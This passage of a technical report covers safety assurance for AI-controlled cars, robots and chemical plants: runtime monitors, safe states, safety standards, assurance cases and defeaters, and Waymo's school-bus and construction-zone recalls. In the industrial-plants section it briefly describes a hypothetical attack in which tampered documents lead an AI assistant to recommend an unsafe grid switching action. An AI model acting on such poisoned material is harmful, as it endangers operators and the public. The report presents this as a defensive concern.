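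Zheng and colleagues call the shortage of precise requirements the "specification bottleneck". For example, "maintain a safe distance" has no exact meaning until someone states the context, the uncertainty and the operating conditions. They propose using language models to draft requirements from regulations and accident reports. One existing tool, TARGET, translates traffic rules into a structured language, checks the result and turns it into simulated test scenes. This check is essential because a formula can be grammatically valid and still omit an exception in the original rule.

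### Assumptions that fail silently

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumptions fail, and often nobody notices that they have. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state that if the model has a property and the assumptions hold, the real system has that property too. If an assumption is false, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't show that the real system has the property.

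Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet only 8.5% of the labels they gave the assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 53.8% for the mathematical model. The sensing share may be somewhat too low because some papers include sensing in a larger model. But they conclude that many analyses implicitly assume accurate sensing. They cite a better example, in which the proof assumes at most a fixed number of lost measurements in any window of a given length. An engineer can check this assumption by counting lost measurements.

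Another option is to test the assumptions again before using the machine somewhere new. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, verify a model that gives a range for the probability of each perception error. They then collect runs in the new environment and calculate how likely the new error probabilities are to lie within those ranges. The final statement gives both a confidence level and a minimum success rate, such as "With 70% confidence, the system succeeds at least 58% of the time."

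In their test, a simulated agent moved towards a target whose position it could only estimate. The confidence score was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four sets of runs from the original environment, and zero for ten environments with a systematic error in the estimates. The score separated the two groups clearly, but the shifts were large. The agent's success rate fell from 100% in the original environment to between 2.5% and 50.5%, which an operator would notice without any statistics. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they couldn't say for certain whether these lay outside the verified model. The score is also a median over all states, so it can be high even when the model fits up to half of them badly.

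Neither check helps if conditions change during a drive, so Zheng and colleagues want monitors that test the assumptions while the machine runs and trigger a Simplex switch if one fails. They acknowledge that some properties can't be monitored because those properties depend on hidden states or future events. Runtime checks are strongest for timing and weakest for perception, as the braking illustration shows. A clock can check the 0.6 s limit on every picture. The car can measure its deceleration only once it has begun to brake. Checking the 2 m limit requires the true distance, which the car is trying to estimate.

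### Networks without an interface

A contract between components requires one to pass a defined output to the other. A vision-language-action model turns camera images directly into movements, so it may contain no distance estimate to which a 2 m limit could apply. Developers could train it to report a distance as well, but its movements would not necessarily depend on that number. They could instead apply the contract to the movements and enforce it with a guard, but the guard would then need its own information about the surroundings.

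In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a different design, the "Foundation Model Assurance Stack", in which large learned models help to interpret the scene but don't control the machine directly. Their output goes into an explicit world model, such as a list of objects with their positions and relations, and the planner works from this model. An entry for a pedestrian would include the supporting evidence, the uncertainty, the place and time for which it is valid, and the conditions under which the detector is reliable. If those conditions fail, the entry should read "unknown" instead of a confident guess.

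Designers write contracts for what passes in and out of this world model. Testers vary its objects and relations to create scenes, and look for violated assumptions. Verifiers prove properties of the parts that have exact specifications, and derive monitors and limits on the machine's actions from them. A Simplex arrangement applies the monitors and limits during operation. When developers replace a learned model, they may only need to check that the new one meets the old contracts and preserves what the interface requires, instead of verifying the whole machine again.

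The explicit list makes many errors easier to find, but it can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the list, in which case the planner's reasoning may be formally correct but rest on a false description of the street. They call this the "neural-symbolic-physical assurance gap" and expect testing to remain necessary wherever nobody can prove that the list matches the street. A list also discards information. A faint shape that is never entered can't make the planner slow down, whereas a network that works directly from the image might react to it.

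The stack is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues report no test of it as a whole. They suggest starting with tasks that have a clear check for correctness, such as translating code or verifying small protective components, before trying to combine contracts across a complete machine. They regard verifying an unrestricted general-purpose model as a distant goal, and don't think safe deployment has to wait for it.

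## Safe states in vehicles, robots and industrial plants

When a guard rejects the AI's command, or a monitor detects that an assumption has failed, the machine needs a safe state to fall back on, which is a condition it can reach and hold with acceptably low risk after a failure. A car that has lost its steering can't reach the hard shoulder, and a drone with an almost empty battery can't keep hovering, so neither option is a safe state in those cases.

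The safe state for much industrial machinery is standing still. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. A warehouse cart can use any of them. Its brakes usually need electricity to stay open, and springs close them when the power fails, so the cart stops even if the battery dies.

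### What happens when the machine stops

A car that stops in a fast lane depends on every driver behind it to avoid a collision. In a hypothetical case, a car stops just past a bend, where following drivers can see only 100 m ahead. A driver who arrives at 30 m/s (108 km/h), reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, and so hits the car at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

A walking robot needs power and working software to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A category 1 stop also ends in a fall unless the robot sits or lies down before the power goes off. A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing only if the balancing software still works, and that software may be what failed.

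In a chemical reactor, cutting the power can stop the stirrer and the cooling pumps while the reaction keeps giving off heat. Even a planned shutdown takes a plant through conditions that its operators rarely see. In April 2018, a refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded while operators were shutting down a unit for maintenance. The US Chemical Safety Board found that air had leaked past a worn valve into equipment containing hydrocarbons.

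The safe state determines what the backup has to be capable of and what a person can usefully do:

| Machine | If everything stops at once | Safe state | What the backup must do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse cart | It stands still | Standing with brakes on | Cut the power so that the springs close the brakes | Press a stop button |
| Car on a fast road | It blocks a lane | Parked clear of traffic | See, steer and brake, perhaps for minutes | Advise the car or arrange recovery once it has stopped |
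| Walking robot | It falls | Sitting or lying down | Balance while it lowers itself | Keep clear, and trigger a controlled descent |
| Chemical reactor | Heat and pressure may build up | Cooled and depressurised | Keep cooling and operate valves in the right order | Follow a rehearsed shutdown procedure |

The safe state also affects how cautious the guard can be. A cart's guard can stop the cart whenever safety is uncertain, because a false alarm delays the cart by only a few seconds. A false alarm on a motorway creates a new hazard, so a car's guard has to be much more accurate.

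A backup that has to perform a demanding task can be less reliable than the main system, because it works only briefly. Suppose a car's main computer fails and the nearest emergency bay is 2 km ahead. At 20 m/s, the backup has to drive for 100 s. If it fails on average once in 10,000 hours of driving, the chance that it fails during those 100 s is about three in a million. This calculation assumes that the backup was working when the main computer failed and that the two don't fail for the same reason.

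A machine's safe state can depend on what it is doing. A robot arm can stop safely when its gripper is empty, but not halfway through pouring molten metal. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that factories approve a safe exit for each stage of a task. Testers can then withdraw the robot's permission to act at random points and compare its response with the approved plan. They should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the motors.

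### Road vehicles

Waymo's *Safety Report* (2021) describes the backups in a driverless car. In normal driving, learned models interpret the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and help plan the car's path. A second computer runs constantly in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. The car has a second braking system, and its steering has two motors with separate controllers and power supplies. A separate collision-avoidance system scans the road immediately ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the main system misses something.

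Most of this duplication protects against faults. The second computer doesn't take over when the first is running normally but has misread the scene, so protection against performance limits depends mainly on the collision-avoidance system and the quality of the main software. The backups also don't guarantee a good place to stop. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars were mostly intact and stationary, but some blocked emergency vehicles.

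The evidence that developers need depends on the kind of failure. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, deals with faults. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and by how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless car can't count on a driver to avoid the harm, so its hazards tend to get stricter levels. ISO 21448 covers performance limits. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for learned components, including how to derive their safety requirements, manage their training data and argue that they are safe enough. A PAS is a provisional document that ISO must convert into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

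The United Nations rules on automated driving (Regulation 185) are not yet binding. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the rules don't cover driver-assistance systems, so they wouldn't apply to Tesla's supervised system.

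*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the rules require an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver. Manufacturers must support their safety case with simulation, track tests and road trials, and show that their simulators are credible.

The rules call a car's safe state a "mitigated risk condition", and regulators are still working out what it requires. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE points out a gap in the draft's reporting duties. Manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach the condition when necessary, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, such as in front of a fire station, or that came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

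Working papers from autumn 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, cover other unresolved issues. A British paper raises the questions of how to define the condition, how to assess its risk, and what a car must do after reaching it. Another suggests that new requirements may be needed for cars that expect remote help and don't get it, as happened in San Francisco. Japan wants to examine systems that use a single model for everything from perception to decision, because investigators may be unable to trace the cause of an accident through such a model.

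### Robots: separation, force and balance

Factories traditionally used fences to protect people from robot arms. When people and robots share a space, engineers mostly keep them apart or limit how hard the robot can hit. The main standard is ISO 10218, and the current edition of its first part dates from February 2025 (ISO, 2025). That edition includes requirements for shared workspaces that were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

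With separation monitoring, a laser scanner or similar sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and a safety controller stops the robot before the two can touch. The required distance allows for how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot itself travels, and errors in the measurement. For an invented arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, and then takes 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop, with 0.2 m allowed for measurement, it is

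1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m,

where 1.6 m/s is the standard assumption for walking speed. If the arm instead relied on a learned model that takes in a new image only every 2.5 s, like one of the models described under computation, the distance would grow to more than 7 m. This is a strong reason to keep the scanner and safety controller separate from the AI.

With force limiting, the robot may touch people but must not hurt them. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for different parts of the body. For a brief impact on the chest, the limit is 280 N, and the document models the chest as a 40 kg mass behind a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If the moving parts of the robot have an effective mass of 10 kg, the two masses together behave like a single mass of

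(40 × 10)/(40 + 10) = 8 kg.

Setting the energy of the impact equal to the energy stored in the spring gives a maximum speed of

280/√(25,000 × 8) ≈ 0.63 m/s.

Limits also apply to pressure, because a narrow edge does more damage than a flat surface at the same force. The calculation still depends on what the robot is holding, since a gentle push that may be harmless with a padded gripper is harmful with a knife.

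Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes an architecture for learned robot control that the German research institute developed for Hitachi. A network trained by trial and error plans the path of an arm that carries a workpiece while a worker enters its space in various ways. Because the training doesn't guarantee safety, the network is surrounded by a "safety envelope" of measures that protect, monitor and check it during operation. Each measure counters a risk that the engineers identified beforehand.

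The researchers ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many completed the task. Each measure increased safety, and combining them all worked better than using any one alone. The envelope sometimes intervened when the network would have finished safely by itself. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

These results support the design, but they come from a simulated arm. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, the true rate of unsafe outcomes could be as high as 3 in 10,000 under the 3/n rule. If workers entered the space 100 times a day, that rate would mean about one unsafe event a month. A factory operator would therefore still want a scanner or force limits that don't depend on the network.

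Separation and force limits don't solve the problem of a robot that falls over. According to a proposal submitted to ISO, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial workplaces. In mid-2026, an ISO committee was reviewing a draft standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, meant to fill this gap. The draft covers legged and other self-balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to humanoids in homes. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which points to publication in about 2028.

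Sales of humanoid robots are moving faster than work on the standard. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of about 82,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, up from some 2,500 in 2024. Until the standard is ready, the simplest protection is an empty zone around the robot that is wider than the robot is tall.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply to robots and other machines from 20 January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, under an amending law of July 2026, AI with a safety function in a machine, such as a vision system that detects people, will no longer have to meet the AI Act's technical requirements directly. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's Article 14 on human oversight, described earlier, therefore no longer applies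 directly to machinery.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that this temporarily leaves manufacturers without comparable AI-specific legal duties. The objection is largely right, although the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is "self-evolving" through machine learning. Manufacturers may dispute whether that includes a network that stops learning before it leaves the factory.

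### Harmless instructions in dangerous places

General-purpose models let a robot follow instructions that nobody programmed in advance. Some of these instructions are harmless as text but dangerous in certain physical settings, like the earlier request for a pan that turns out to be full of hot oil.

Researchers have built benchmarks to test how models judge such cases. In *SafeAgentBench* (2024), Yin, Pang and colleagues gave language-model agents 750 tasks in a simulated home, many involving hazards such as fire or electric shock. The most cautious agent refused only 10% of the hazardous tasks described in detail. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models agree with people about which robot behaviour is acceptable. With the best set of written rules, the model agreed with people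 84.3% of the time.

Both benchmarks tested models that are now well behind the best ones. Current models would probably score higher, but they would need to score far higher to be a sufficient safeguard on their own. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most would be harmless, such as dropping a sock, but a hospital could not tolerate many harmful ones. A high benchmark score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a model can recognise a hazard in a written question but miss it in a cluttered room.

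Feng and colleagues recommend checking each proposed action against physical constraints and also checking what the instruction means in context. The physical check can enforce a speed limit whatever the model proposes. But it can't account for hot oil in a pan unless another part of the system identifies the oil, which requires learned perception. For now, operators can reduce the risk more reliably by restricting the setting, for example by letting a kitchen robot handle only cold food and plastic dishes.

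### Industrial plants

Chemical plants and refineries normally have two separate automatic systems. The ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and acts only when a reading crosses a fixed limit. It then takes the process to a safe state, for example by closing the feed and opening a vent. The switch that failed to stop the overflow at Buncefield was meant to provide this kind of independent protection.

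IEC 61511, which is based on the general standard IEC 61508, sets the requirements for safety instrumented systems in the process industry. Engineers estimate how often the process will need the system and how much risk is tolerable, then choose a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. At SIL 2, for example, the system may fail on at most one in 100 demands.

Suppose a shut-off valve sticks open once in 100 years on average, and only the annual test reveals it. A stuck valve stays hidden for half a year on average, so the probability that it is stuck when needed is

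0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

If the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years and everything else in the safety system works, the valve fails to stop it once in 2,000 years. Adding a second valve in series would reduce the failure probability by a factor of 150 if the valves stuck independently of each other. If 5% of failures affect both valves at once, perhaps because the same deposit clogs them, the factor is only about 18.

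A learned controller can act within a plant's ordinary control system because the safety argument relies little on that system. Under IEC 61511, engineers can't assume that an ordinary control system, however good, fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The learned controller can still affect safety by changing how often the protection has to act. If it runs the plant closer to its limits to save energy, and the pressure rises out of control every year instead of every ten years, the valve in the example fails to stop it once in 200 years.

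The Japanese company Yokogawa tried this arrangement in early 2022 at a chemical plant owned by JSR. A controller trained by reinforcement learning ran a distillation column for 35 days, adjusting valves through the plant's ordinary control system, and JSR later adopted it for regular use. The trial showed that learned control is practical, but it is weak evidence of safety, because 35 days without a failure are compatible with an average of one every 12 days. A separate safety system makes such a trial reasonable.

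Government agencies advise more caution. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity authorities. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance sorts uses of AI by their place in the plant:

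| Level | Equipment | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and valves | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Control-room systems | Early warning of equipment problems |
| 3 | Site-wide systems | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for planning and analysis |

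The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they can produce plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. When the AI's performance falls below a set threshold, the plant should revert to conventional automation or manual control. This only works if the staff can still run the plant by hand, so the guidance also calls for training to preserve those skills.

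The agencies want evidence from tests on a separate rig, then on realistic equipment outside production, and finally in the working plant. Operators should know how many false alarms to expect for each real one, to avoid adding to alarm floods, and should log the AI's inputs and outputs. The guidance is voluntary and lets operators set the thresholds. The agencies acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards these plants require, and that existing AI standards mostly address office computing.

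Network connections can undermine the separation between the two systems. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The agencies therefore prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. This protects against direct commands from the AI, but operators can still act on its bad advice. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical electricity grid where an attacker tampers with documents that an AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and a tired operator carries it out.

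The functional safety standards predate these uses of AI. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and that of IEC 61511 from 2016, with an amendment in 2017. IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, discusses how learned components could fit into safety functions but sets no requirements. In practice, engineers keep learned components out of the safety instrumented system. This has little disadvantage because simple measurements such as pressure and level are usually enough to trigger a shutdown.

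### Methods by layer and sector

The table gives the best-fitting method for each layer in each sector, followed by its main gap.

| Layer | Road vehicles | Robots | Industrial plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | **Different sensor types, with measured error bounds.** Fog and rain can degrade several at once, and the bounds don't cover people the car never detects. | **Safety-rated scanners.** They measure where a person is but not whether the robot is holding something dangerous. | **Separate gauges for control and protection.** The same deposit or maintenance mistake can disable both. |
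| Computation | **A second computer and strict deadlines.** It takes over after a fault but not when the first computer misreads the scene. | **A safety controller separate from the AI.** It can't judge whether an instruction is dangerous in its setting. | **Separate safety logic without learned components.** An attacker may reach it through the network. |
| Control | **A safety filter and a backup that can pull over.** Both need perception, which usually means machine learning. | **Limits on speed, force and separation.** They don't prevent a walking robot from falling. | **A safety instrumented system.** It covers only the hazards that engineers listed, and shutting down has its own risks. |
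| Human oversight | **Remote advice for decisions that can wait.** One event can make many cars ask for help at once. | **Stop buttons and restricted areas.** Cutting the power can drop a load or the robot itself. | **Trained operators who approve the AI's advice.** Under time pressure, they may accept a plausible mistake. |

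## Assurance cases: joining the evidence and keeping it valid

These methods produce test logs, proofs, error bounds and staffing records, often from teams that work separately. An assurance case connects them to one claim about the whole machine. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as a hierarchy of steps, each of which derives a parent claim from subclaims or directly from evidence. Someone who doubts the top claim can follow the steps down to the evidence.

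### A small case for the braking car

Suppose the team responsible for the car in the illustration makes this top claim: "In service, when the car estimates that a person is standing 30 m ahead, it stops in time in at least 92% of encounters." The evidence in this example is invented.

| Layer | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | In 95% of encounters, the person is at most 2 m closer than estimated | 99 measured errors, of which the 95th smallest is 2 m |
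| Computation | In 99%, the brakes act within 0.6 s | 300 timed runs, none slower |
| Control | In 99%, the car is travelling at no more than 15 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 300 emergency stops on a dry track, all within these limits |
| Human oversight | 99% of encounters happen on a dry road, because staff withdraw the car before rain | 300 encounters picked at random from a trial service, none on a wet road |

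The oversight subclaim concerns rain because staff can protect an assumption that the braking figure depends on, whereas nobody could take over in the two seconds before impact.

If all four conditions hold, the car needs at most

2 + 15 × 0.6 + 18.75 = 29.75 m,

so it stops in time. The failure rates add up to at most 5% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 8%, as they did for contracts, which leaves 92%. A real car would need a far stricter claim and far more evidence, but the structure could stay the same.

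The team also has to divide its allowed chance of error among the tests. A test of 300 clean trials has up to a 5% chance of passing a component that is worse than its 1% limit. With three such tests, the chance of passing at least one bad component could reach 15%. To keep the total at 5%, the team can allow each test a third of that, which requires ln(60)/0.01, or about 410, clean trials per subclaim.

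### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. A claim might be false, the evidence might be unreliable, or the claim might not follow from the evidence even if the evidence is sound. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the assurance case, engineers investigate defeaters and record both the defeaters and the results in the case itself.

For example, a reviewer of the braking case points out that the engineers did the timed runs with every other program on the chip switched off. The engineers repeat the runs with the permitted programs that slow the system most, and the slowest reaction takes 0.58 s. This refutes the defeater, and they record it so that the next reviewer doesn't need to raise it again.

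Another reviewer notices that the brake tests used new tyres. On worn tyres the car decelerates at only 5.5 m/s², so the braking distance grows to 20.45 m and the total to 31.45 m. The engineers cannot rebut this defeater, so they have to change the car or the claim. Lowering the speed limit to 14.5 m/s would reduce the total to 29.8 m.

The most serious defeater is that the top claim, like the error bounds described under sensing, leaves out anyone the detector misses. The team therefore rewrites the claim to cover everyone standing 30 m ahead and adds a fifth subclaim, that the detector misses at most 1% of them. This lowers the guaranteed rate to 91% and requires several hundred more test encounters.

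Some defeaters remain after investigation. For example, a bit flip could delay the brakes, but the engineers may judge this too unlikely to justify a second processor. They then record it as a residual doubt, with their reasons, so that whoever approves the car knowingly accepts the risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that a strong case should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. It should rest on established theories and survive a debate in which reviewers argue against it. Assurance 2.0 also aims for subclaims that guarantee the parent claim rather than just make it more likely, so each step needs a side-claim that explains why the subclaims are sufficient. In the braking case, the side-claim would have to include the assumption that the person stands still, because the margin is only 0.25 m and someone walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s would cover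 4.65 m in the 3.1 s before it stops.

Indefeasibility is probably too high a standard for claims that rest on learned perception, because nobody can rule out that the detector will fail on an unfamiliar posture or coat. It is still a useful aim because it makes engineers write down what they would otherwise assume.

Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence by comparing how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. If the car never reacts late, 300 runs without a late reaction are certain. If it reacts late 1% of the time, the probability of that result is about 5%, so the result favours the first possibility by about 20 to 1. But a car that reacts late only when other programs are running would also pass 300 runs with those programs switched off. The ratio is then close to 1, so the test provides almost no evidence about how the car reacts in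 traffic.

### AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600

Engineers can use published guidance to build a case. The University of York offers two free guides, AMLAS (2021) for a single learned component and SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments, 2022) for a whole autonomous system. UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a voluntary American standard for the safety of autonomous products.

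| | AMLAS | SACE | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One learned component | The system in its surroundings | The product over its whole life, including maintenance and suppliers |
| What developers must produce | Evidence and argument in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment | Evidence and argument in eight stages, including hazardous scenarios, design and operation outside the intended conditions | A safety case that addresses long lists of topics |
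| How they get there | Templates for each part of the argument | Templates for each part of the argument | Any method they can justify |
| Outside check | Left to the developer and regulator | Left to the developer and regulator | Assessment by someone independent of the development team |

To apply AMLAS to the braking car, the developers would start from the requirement that distance errors stay within 2 m. They would have to justify their data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The calibration set described under sensing, with 94 errors from daylight and five from dusk, would not be balanced if the car often drove at dusk. The developers would then verify the detector on data not used to develop it.

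AMLAS users take the 2 m limit as given, so the method can't reveal that the limit is wrong. SACE can expose such an error because its users derive requirements like this one from hazardous scenarios. SACE users must also argue that the car stays safe when it leaves its operational design domain, for example when rain starts before staff can withdraw the car.

UL 4600 doesn't prescribe how to derive a limit and sets no numerical pass mark for risk. Its lists help expose omissions, and a section on maintenance might well have prompted the question about tyres. The lists also carry a danger, because it is easier for an assessor to confirm that a case mentions tyres than to confirm that its argument about them is sound. The three documents are compatible, so a developer could put an AMLAS argument about the detector inside a SACE case for the car, and then have an assessor check the whole case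 against UL 4600.

### A sound case and a conforming organisation

A case is sound if its evidence is true and its argument holds. An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 by managing its AI as that standard requires, without having a sound case. A company may have trained staff, complete records and an approved procedure for checking distance errors, but the procedure may specify a 4 m limit that lets the car hit people. Conversely, a small workshop with no management system could have a sound case for a slow cart on a fenced track.

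Surve and colleagues examined this gap in June 2026 with CEDAR-42001, the method behind the fictitious fleet audit in the first section. It keeps the auditor's verdict on each requirement and adds the affected layer of the machine, the maturity of the practice and a recommended action. To test it, they invented a robot company, Meridian Robotics, wrote its policies and records, and assessed them with 159 questions. The answers to 143 questions conformed, but only 49 of those (34.3%) reached the "High-assurance" category.

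An answer counted as "High" if it averaged at least 2.5 out of 4 for monitoring, improvement and integration across layers. Meridian was weak in two of these, averaging 1.86 for monitoring and 1.65 for integration overall. The company did not monitor its models' performance in service. It had also left its communication network out of the management system's scope, although the network carried the fleet's stop messages.

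Surve and colleagues invented both the records and the scale, so the result can't be generalised to real companies. They also didn't test whether a second assessor would give the same scores. Of the 159 answers, 127 concerned governance and only 32 concerned a particular layer. A low score means that the records contain little evidence of monitoring or improvement, but it doesn't show that a safeguard is ineffective.

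They also applied the method to the Cruise crash. The public record was enough to answer only 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. This is unsurprising because accident reports describe what went wrong and rarely mention routine work that went well. A fairer test would have several auditors independently apply CEDAR-42001 to real companies and compare the results with technical inspections of the companies' machines.

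### Updates, retraining and new cities

An assurance case applies to one version of a machine in one set of conditions. When either changes, engineers have to work out which evidence is still valid. For the braking car, the result might be:

| Change | Evidence to replace | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | Distance errors and missed people | Brake tests, and timed runs if the network's structure and the chip are unchanged |
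| Updating other software on the chip | Timed runs, and distance errors if the car now drives differently | Brake tests |
| Moving to a new city | Distance errors, missed people and the wet-road record | Timed runs |

A new city may also invalidate the brake tests. A 5% downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², as much as the worn tyres did. Reusing the old evidence therefore requires an argument that the new city is similar in the relevant ways.

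Such a table lists only the dependencies that engineers know about, so they also need indicators from the field to reveal the others. UL 4600 calls these safety performance indicators. Each one attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the case, and crossing the threshold reopens the claim. In the braking case, the claim is that at most 1% of reactions are late, or 100 in a batch of 10,000. If the team sets the threshold at 130, a car that meets the claim will cross it by chance less than once in 400 batches.

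Other useful indicators for the car are weak braking, encounters on wet roads, interventions by the guard, and the share of distance estimates that a later close-up reading corrects by more than 2 m. Complaints and police citations also matter because they can reveal hazards that the car's sensors missed. One serious violation of a kind that should never happen should be enough to reopen the case. A fleet's crash rate changes too slowly for this purpose, since a dangerous driving pattern may cause hundreds of near misses before anyone gets hurt. The indicators also depend on good records, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that logging may count as a critical function because investigators need the logs after a failure.

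### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, explains how a change elsewhere in the software made this feature dangerous. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' behaviour. As a result, when a Waymo car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes judged that the car was in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

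An engineer reviewing the August update would have had to know that a courtesy rule elsewhere in the software depended on those predictions. Field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first event. By then the cars had received 12 related citations, but no collisions had resulted. The recall, filed in December, covered 3,067 vehicles.

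On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA has not disclosed the total number of incidents and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

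The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is only weak evidence against it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and much more time has passed since. If, hypothetically, there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from ten to three.

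But even a 70% reduction would not support the safety claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses. The recall report supports a narrower claim, that the software no longer gives priority to getting out of a bus's way. Other causes can produce the same violation. In the Austin case of January 2026, eight weeks after the fix, a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus was not signalling. Correcting the courtesy rule would not have prevented that error. When a company reopens an assurance case after a failure, it therefore has to re-examine the whole claim as well as the newly found cause.

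### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo made several rounds of repairs to how its vehicles handle freeway construction zones. The first two rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), another Waymo submission. The last two come from Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026), which quotes the later federal filing, 26E086.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
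|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and began to resume service on 25 June |
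| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight more incidents | Updated the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| A few days later | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Filed a recall on 19 November |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the DMV cited two events. On 5 November, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because the incursions had continued despite corrective measures.

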